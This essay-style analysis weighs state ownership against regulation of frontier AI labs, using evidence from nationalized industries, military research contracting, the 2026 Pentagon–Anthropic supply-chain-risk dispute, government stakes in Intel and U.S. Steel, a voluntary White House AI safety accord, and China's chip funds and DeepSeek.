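Regulation may have mattered more than ownership. *Economic Performance in Regulated and Unregulated Environments* (Caves, Christensen and Swanson, 1981) compared Canadian railways with American ones, which were mostly private but much more heavily regulated. Productivity grew far faster on the Canadian railways, although natural conditions favored the American ones. This is evidence against burdensome rules for private AI labs, and also against the claim that private ownership is enough to make firms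 productive. But the American rules controlled prices and routes, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a required safety test would affect AI labs.

### Paying others to do research

Unlike a railway, which does much the same work every year, a frontier lab is trying to do something new. The closest ownership study in Megginson and Netter's survey compared 35 government and 57 private Arctic expeditions between 1818 and 1909. Private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while government expeditions had most of the lost ships and deaths. Greater risk-taking by government crews doesn't seem to explain this, because it should also have led them to more discoveries. The difference remained after the study accounted for each expedition's goals, country, decade and leader's experience.

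Governments usually support research by paying others to do it. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development gave companies and universities more than 2,000 contracts for work on radar, penicillin and other military needs. It also managed research on the atomic bomb until the Army took over. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat used patents to study the effects of this spending. They measured the share of wartime patents the office had funded for each field of technology in each county, then compared patenting before and after the war.

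Places and fields that received more of the money later patented considerably more than others, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. They also gained more high-technology companies and jobs. The study is good evidence that public money can have lasting effects when existing organizations do the work. But it doesn't compare those organizations with a state laboratory doing the same research, and the war helped the office by making scientists eager to contribute.

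A more recent study tests how closely a government should specify what it wants. The US Air Force traditionally gave small companies research awards for topics it had chosen. One topic, quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, was to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it could use.

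Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won a competition with companies that narrowly lost. The two groups should be nearly alike, so the award probably caused any later difference between them. Winning an open competition led to more military contracts outside the program, more venture capital and more patents. Winning a conventional one had no positive effect on new technology, but it made a company more likely to keep winning awards from the same program.

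Open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer ties to the military, but Howell and colleagues found that openness helped even apart from that. Their study compared open with conventional competitions, although SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology companies, complained that an early version did not. SBTC also complained that the Air Force had spent $1 billion on open topics over three years.

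These results count against a centralized AI project that would prescribe all its researchers' work. They are less informative about AI safety, because Howell and colleagues measured success partly by venture capital and patents, and the safety research that most needs public money may be research no investor would fund. A government would probably have to specify that work itself.

### How far AI resembles the earlier programs

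The earlier programs differ from frontier AI in ways that could help or hurt a state project.

| | Nuclear weapons | Space | Public health | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise at the start | Mostly universities | Government laboratories and aircraft companies | Drug companies, universities and agencies | A few private labs |
| Customers | One government | Governments, later satellite companies | Mainly governments in an emergency | Many millions of people and companies |
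| Goal | A working bomb | Clear for Apollo, vague for the Shuttle | Clear for vaccines, vague for contact tracing | No agreed finish line |
| Check on success | A test explosion | A flight | A trial or a count of cases | Benchmarks and sales, with no good test of safety |
| Pay | About what scientists already earned | Civil service and ordinary company pay | Company pay for vaccines, civil service pay at agencies | Tens of millions of dollars for top researchers |
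| Speed of change | Designs lasted for years | Rockets lasted for decades | Months in an emergency, otherwise years | Months |
| Secrecy | Extreme | Low at NASA | Low, except for biological weapons | Secret methods, public products |
| Rivals | Germany, then the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union, later private companies | Several vaccine makers, but one official American test at first | Several American labs and Chinese ones |

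AI most resembles the COVID-19 vaccines in where the experts work. In 1942 the Army could hire physicists from universities because few private employers wanted them and the country was at war. In 2020 the people who knew how to make vaccines worked for drug companies, and the government paid those companies instead of trying to replace them.

The state programs that did well usually had a clear test of success, such as an explosion, a landing or a trial with thousands of volunteers. A state AI project would have clear tests of what its models could do but, like private labs, would lack a comparable test of whether they were safe. It might therefore match private labs on capability and still do badly on safety, the problem its supporters most want it to solve.

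The comparison also depends on the project's purpose. A program that built AI only for the armed forces would have one customer, a narrower goal and much more secrecy, so it would look more like the nuclear column. A public service offering models to everyone would have to satisfy the same users as private labs and keep up with those labs.

### Buying instead of building

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that governments usually buy general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy, instead of taking over their development. In the early 1960s, for example, the Air Force's missile program and NASA's Apollo program bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made. The companies then sold better and cheaper chips to everyone else.

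Governments do sometimes build or seize a general-purpose technology, especially when companies can't easily charge for it or the country is at war. The American military developed GPS and still runs it, and the Defense Department paid for the network that grew into the internet. During the First World War, the federal government took control of the country's telephone companies for about a year.

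Buying works best when no single supplier can dictate terms to the buyer. A government that distrusts one electricity company or computer maker can usually find another. If one AI lab pulled far ahead, as Cotra fears, the government would lose that protection and be closer to the position of a country with a private army. Tabarrok's argument is therefore strongest while several labs are closely matched.

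The Pentagon already depends on this approach. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) notes that the Pentagon's AI strategies assume continued commercial innovation, and argues that freely available models could give it more suppliers to choose from. But the Pentagon has long struggled to buy from commercial technology companies. DARPA, its advanced research agency, used a new, more flexible type of agreement to give $4 million to a start-up making gallium arsenide chips. Congress extended this type of agreement to the rest of the department in 1994 and later passed further reforms. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) concludes that these reforms have not yet achieved their promised results.

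### Can a government run a frontier lab?

In a March 2026 column for The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nationalizing AI would cost the United States its lead. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), his main reason is organizational capacity. Top-down control worked for the Manhattan Project, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more involved in the economy. Governments also have a poor record with advanced software and would struggle to pay top researchers.

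China is Cowen's best evidence against state ownership, because its government could have put AI development in state laboratories and mostly didn't. It is weaker evidence for leaving labs alone, since the Chinese state has many ways to direct private companies. The rest of his argument is about who has built frontier models so far, and no government is known to have tried to build one with a comparable budget.

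The record on software is also mixed. When the US government opened its health insurance website in October 2013, only six people enrolled on the first day. A small team that included engineers from technology companies then got it working for most users within two months. Intelligence agencies have sometimes been ahead of everyone else in mathematics and computing. By 1973, staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. American academics published the same ideas a few years later. GCHQ made little use of its discovery and kept it secret until 1997, so the public gained nothing from its head start.

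Pay is a smaller obstacle to a state AI lab than it looks. Paying 200 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $2 billion, which is little compared with the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell thought it might soon cost to train a single model. Civil service rules would forbid such salaries, but they don't cover most scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, who work for the contractors that run the labs. A state AI lab could use the same arrangement if Congress were willing to defend the salaries to voters.

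Cowen's deepest worry is that the government with the strongest AI "becomes the bad guy itself", rather than that it will be incompetent. This warning ends the column and is quoted in *The AI arms race*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He cites the Vietnam War as a reminder that American power can do harm, and recommends that the military buy carefully from private companies.

### Staff who can leave

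In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier-lab employee, makes a more detailed case that control would destroy what the government wanted to control. jhallard argues that a lab differs from a steel mill because nobody has a reliable recipe for the next model. Much of the knowledge in a lab is tacit, so people learn it by experience and can't easily write it down. A government can seize computers and model files, but it can't seize that knowledge or force a researcher to work hard.

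The people who have this knowledge are unusually free to leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich. Hiring them isn't enough to build a leading lab. Meta offered researchers from other labs pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had not regained a place among the top American labs when jhallard wrote.

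The essay extends the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic into a hypothetical scenario in which the government's demands keep growing. The company's staff first work a little more slowly, then three or four key people resign within about a month. Investors become nervous, so the lab can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for board seats. Security clearances then divide the staff, customers leave, and the government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier. The soft budget constraint could plausibly arise this way, because the government's own pressure would have led to the rescue.

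A slowdown would matter because the American lead is short. jhallard put it at about seven months over Chinese labs in early 2026. If a centralized project absorbed every American lab and progressed at three-quarters of the labs' former speed, it would lose a quarter of a month of its lead each month and the whole lead in 28 months. At half speed, the lead would last 14 months. A merged project might instead speed up by pooling the labs' chips, as Hadshar and Davidson noted, so the result depends on whether the extra computing power outweighs the loss of people and competition.

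Governments have hired strong AI researchers when they tried. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, well above ordinary civil service pay but well below what frontier labs offer. In 2024 its American counterpart appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback. These hires fit the evidence from Zambia that public jobs can attract people who are talented and keen to serve.

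But both institutes test other organizations' models. That work needs dozens of excellent people, while building a frontier model takes a much larger organization that works well together. A researcher who likes testing models for the public may not want to build them for the military. The institutes are good evidence that a government can staff a capable regulator, but weaker evidence that it can staff a lab.

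Labs may not depend on scarce staff for long, because they are trying to automate their own research. In jhallard's comparison, a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under government pressure, while one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be more like a defense contractor. The government has decades of experience managing defense contractors, and it can replace an executive or offer one a contract much more easily than it can win over hundreds of researchers. It might therefore gain control of a working lab by waiting until the research is largely automated.

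Automation would also weaken a safeguard. Researchers who can resign can also refuse to build something or warn outsiders about a hidden fault, as engineers did, with limited success, in the nuclear weapons and Shuttle programs. If AI did most of the work, a government that took over a lab would lose less of the lab's ability when researchers quit, but far fewer people inside could object to how officials used it.

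## How governments have used power over AI companies since 2025

Private companies, like researchers, can refuse a government's demands. In February 2026, Anthropic refused one from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The lawsuits that followed made officials' emails, memos and threats public, so this dispute is easier to judge than most.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

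American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

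In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predated what AI can do with Americans' data.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat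 Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal label on March 4. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, with the comment "we are very close here". Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

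The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had turned hostile in the press. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later explained that his claim about operational decisions referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them for an exception to either limit.

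Anthropic answered that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use of Claude. The company also said that it can't see the military's prompts, and that it can't change or switch off a model it has delivered. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using.

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so two courts reviewed it and reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the first label along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

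In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly and, in the majority's view, doesn't require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

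The second label remains in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

### Punishment, procurement or a rival's gain?

This dispute fits Fred McChesney's theory of "rent extraction" better than Stigler's theory, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, because here the company was the target. McChesney, an American legal scholar, argued in 1987 that politicians can gain by threatening to take something from a company and then accepting a concession to leave it alone. They lose little by making the threat, and outsiders may never learn of it.

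The size of the punishment makes the threat effective. Suppose keeping its two limits is worth $500 million to a lab, in reputation and in staff who would otherwise leave. If refusing cost only a $200 million contract, the lab would refuse. If officials could also stop military contractors from dealing with it, costing it another $3 billion, and the courts had an even chance of overturning that ban, refusing would cost $1.7 billion on average, and the lab would give in. Anthropic refused anyway, and says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

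Part of the Pentagon's conduct also has an ordinary explanation, since any buyer might drop a supplier that could cut it off in an emergency. Hart and colleagues argued that a private owner of a vital weapon could withhold it in this way, and the appeals court's majority worried about something similar, AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. But this doesn't explain why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, or why officials kept seeking to work with the company. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports cited in Judge Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

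A rival could also have encouraged the punishment. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for favoring regulation. But Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture would require evidence that a competitor sought the label, and the court record contains none. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* instead has some evidence against capture. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, and several technology trade associations also supported it. Olson would expect companies to leave such a fight to others, but officials could use the label as a precedent against any of them. Rozenshtein and Ball also filed briefs for Anthropic.

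Because Anthropic was privately owned, it could refuse, sue and explain itself in public, and the Pentagon could not make it remove the two limits. The managers of a state-owned lab would have had to obey or resign. Supporters of state control can object that an unelected company set limits on how an elected government may fight. Trump made this argument against Anthropic from the right, and Ackerman's argument for public ownership from the left is similar.

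### Shares in Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. About two weeks later, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, just under 10 percent of the chip maker, at $20.47 each. It paid the $8.9 billion with money it had already promised Intel, including $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Trump said afterward that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

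Trump's own account of the Intel deal makes it look like rent extraction. But taking shares in return for a subsidy is also a reasonable way to protect taxpayers, and Senator Sanders, who agrees with Trump on little else, supported it. The deal gave the government little formal control. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions, an arrangement similar to the passive stake that Kalash recommends. By January 2026, the shares were worth more than twice what the government had paid. Intel warned investors that having the American government as a large shareholder might hurt its sales abroad, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue.

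In June 2025, Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in return for a "golden share", which gave the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, but gave the government no ordinary ownership of the company. In September, U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop sending steel there for processing but would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned the company that Trump would use his veto, and it reversed the decision.

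Public choice theory predicts this kind of intervention on behalf of 800 workers and their town, but officials may simply have been enforcing the takeover agreement, which protected Granite City until 2027. The two explanations can both be true, because politicians had put the plant into the agreement. Keeping the plant may not have been wasteful, either. In December 2025, the company announced that it would restart a blast furnace there because customers wanted more steel.

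The golden share gave officials more power than a 10% stake in Intel did. Someone judging a proposed government stake in an AI lab would therefore need to know its voting and veto rights as well as its size.

### Would a lab want the government as a shareholder?

Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent stake in large AI companies and Trump's remarks about a partnership with the public both came in June 2026. In July, news reports said that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that valuation, 5 percent would be worth around $70 billion, nearly eight times what the government paid for its Intel shares.

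A company might give away that much for several reasons. Its leaders may believe that the public should share in the profits of AI. They may also want insurance against a larger loss. If OpenAI thought that a 5 percent gift would prevent the government from taking 50 percent, the gift would be worth making as long as the chance of the larger loss was above one in ten. Or they may expect a government that shares in the company's profits to treat it more leniently.

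Anthropic was absent from the reported talks. Its fight with the Pentagon is an obvious reason, but it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and labs may hold talks that reporters never hear about. If the government took a stake in OpenAI alone, it would profit from one lab while excluding that lab's main rival from military work. Even honest procurement officials would then struggle to convince anyone that they had chosen between the two on merit. Equal stakes in every leading lab would remove this conflict but would still give officials a reason to protect all of them from newcomers, as NetChoice fears.

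### From a testing order to a voluntary accord

While the Pentagon was punishing one AI lab, the White House asked fairly little of the labs as a whole. In May 2026, it made agreements with AI developers to test their models and drafted an executive order that asked for access to the most advanced models 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign the order later that month but postponed it. The version he signed on June 2 asked for access 30 days before release and left participation voluntary. Defense One reported the signing under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

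PPC Land (2026), citing an AI consultant, attributes the delay to pressure from the industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, adds that Sacks surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump himself explained the delay by saying such a policy could dull America's technological edge.

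The order comes closest to a case of capture, because people with a financial interest in AI objected and the policy moved in their direction. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Carpenter calls this "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules instead of using them to keep out competitors. Under their standard, capture also depends on whether the change harmed the public, and nobody knows yet what a tester would find in 90 days but miss in 30. Whether the order weakened the rules also depends on the starting point. In January 2025, Trump had scrapped President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results, so even a 30-day review was a move back toward oversight. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the June order and a security memorandum four days later as more cautious than the administration's earlier stance.

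Outsiders have had trouble checking how the review works. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review's rules. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for stronger AI policy. If the rules stay confidential, a lab could get easier treatment than its rivals without outsiders noticing. OpenAI, by contrast, publicly proposed its own federal framework. This is lobbying by a company the rules would cover, but other people can read the proposal and respond to it.

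On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The one-page accord calls for each company to set up internal safety controls, have outsiders audit them, and have an independent board committee review the results. It followed a series of safety failures at the labs. The accord has no legal force. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

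In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Vice President Vance defended the administration's approach, presenting work with AI companies as better than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, so it doesn't rule out stricter rules. Amodei, who has asked for slower development, signed it but called it only "a start".

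The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House announced some after its AI task force met with the companies.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

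The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards for them to check, and the boards are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their auditors, the same weakness that credit ratings had before the 2008 financial crisis. The dates are still an improvement, because journalists and rivals can now see whether a company has missed one.

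Stigler expected industries to ask government for protection against new competitors, but the June order and the accord offer none. Neither requires a license or limits who may build a model. The labs also did not all want the same thing, since Amodei has asked for more restraint than Sacks would accept. Officials who sincerely believe that rules would help China win could have written the same documents even if no one had lobbied them. They may also have had few alternatives, because Congress has passed no law requiring labs to submit to testing.

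A voluntary promise is also less voluntary when a company may suffer for refusing. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines with the company. Anthropic had its own reasons to sign an accord on safety, and there is no evidence that anyone threatened it, but other companies had seen what happened to a lab that refused the government.

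Weak oversight is a failure of regulation and is little evidence about state ownership. It is most awkward for people who want private developers to operate under public rules, because their position depends on a government willing to enforce those rules. It would support state control only if there were reason to think the same officials would be more careful with a lab of their own.

### Chip funds and private labs in China

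China offers a comparison between a technology the state paid for directly and one it mostly left to private companies. In 2014, the government created a national fund, usually called the Big Fund, to invest in chip makers. It raised about 139 billion yuan at first, 204 billion more in 2019 and another 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. Local governments added their own money.

In 2022, Chinese investigators detained the head of the Big Fund and several people who had managed its investments. They also pursued Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip company that later went bankrupt. In 2025, a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption, finding that he had taken state assets worth about 470 million yuan. In Wuhan, a local government backed a chip factory planned to cost more than 100 billion yuan. The founders had almost no experience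 of making chips, and the project collapsed before it produced any.

Krueger and Tullock would recognize the pattern, in which large sums handed out by a few officials attract people who are better at getting money than at using it. However, the losses that courts have attributed to corruption are small compared with the funds. The state also punished some of the offenders, though outsiders can't tell how much politics influenced the choice of targets. State support also helped the chip maker SMIC produce advanced phone processors by 2023, despite American export controls.

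Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 without being chosen by a ministry, using money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before American controls tightened. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. The lab's history supports Cowen's argument that even China relied on private labs for its best models. But Zhipu, another leading Chinese lab, grew out of Tsinghua University and took money from state funds. Chip factories also cost billions and take years to build, so private investors might have avoided chipmaking under any government.

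Chinese officials took more interest in DeepSeek after it succeeded. News reports in 2025 said that some of its staff faced limits on foreign travel. In August, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The training runs failed repeatedly, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. Regulators also told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips.

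A public choice theorist would point out that Huawei gained a protected market while the labs lost time. Chinese officials also had a good security reason, since Washington could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips at any time. We can't tell from this episode which motive mattered more, because either would have led to the same instructions.

The Chinese state also holds golden shares. In 2021, a government-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Such arrangements let the Chinese state influence companies it hardly owns, much as the American government does at U.S. Steel.

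### Capture and pressure together

Pressure by officials is better documented than capture by companies. U.S. officials publicly threatened Intel's chief executive and Anthropic, and reportedly threatened U.S. Steel in private. Chinese officials steered DeepSeek toward a supplier that couldn't yet meet its needs. The evidence for capture is thinner because it comes mainly from the weakening of the June order, and the industry's critics and the administration disagree about why that order changed, though they agree on what changed.

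The two can occur together, because an administration with wide discretion can give light rules and contracts to companies that cooperate and punish one that doesn't. Companies then have reason both to lobby and to obey. This only partly describes what has happened in the United States. Anthropic signed the same accord as its rivals, and some agencies kept working with it while others cut it off, so the government was hardly following a single plan.

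These cases are few and recent, and all the American ones come from a single administration. They also overrepresent conflicts that became public. Judge Lin's order quotes officials' emails because Anthropic refused and went to court. A lab that quietly gave in to the same threat would have left no such record, so officials may pressure companies more often than these cases suggest, and companies may resist less.
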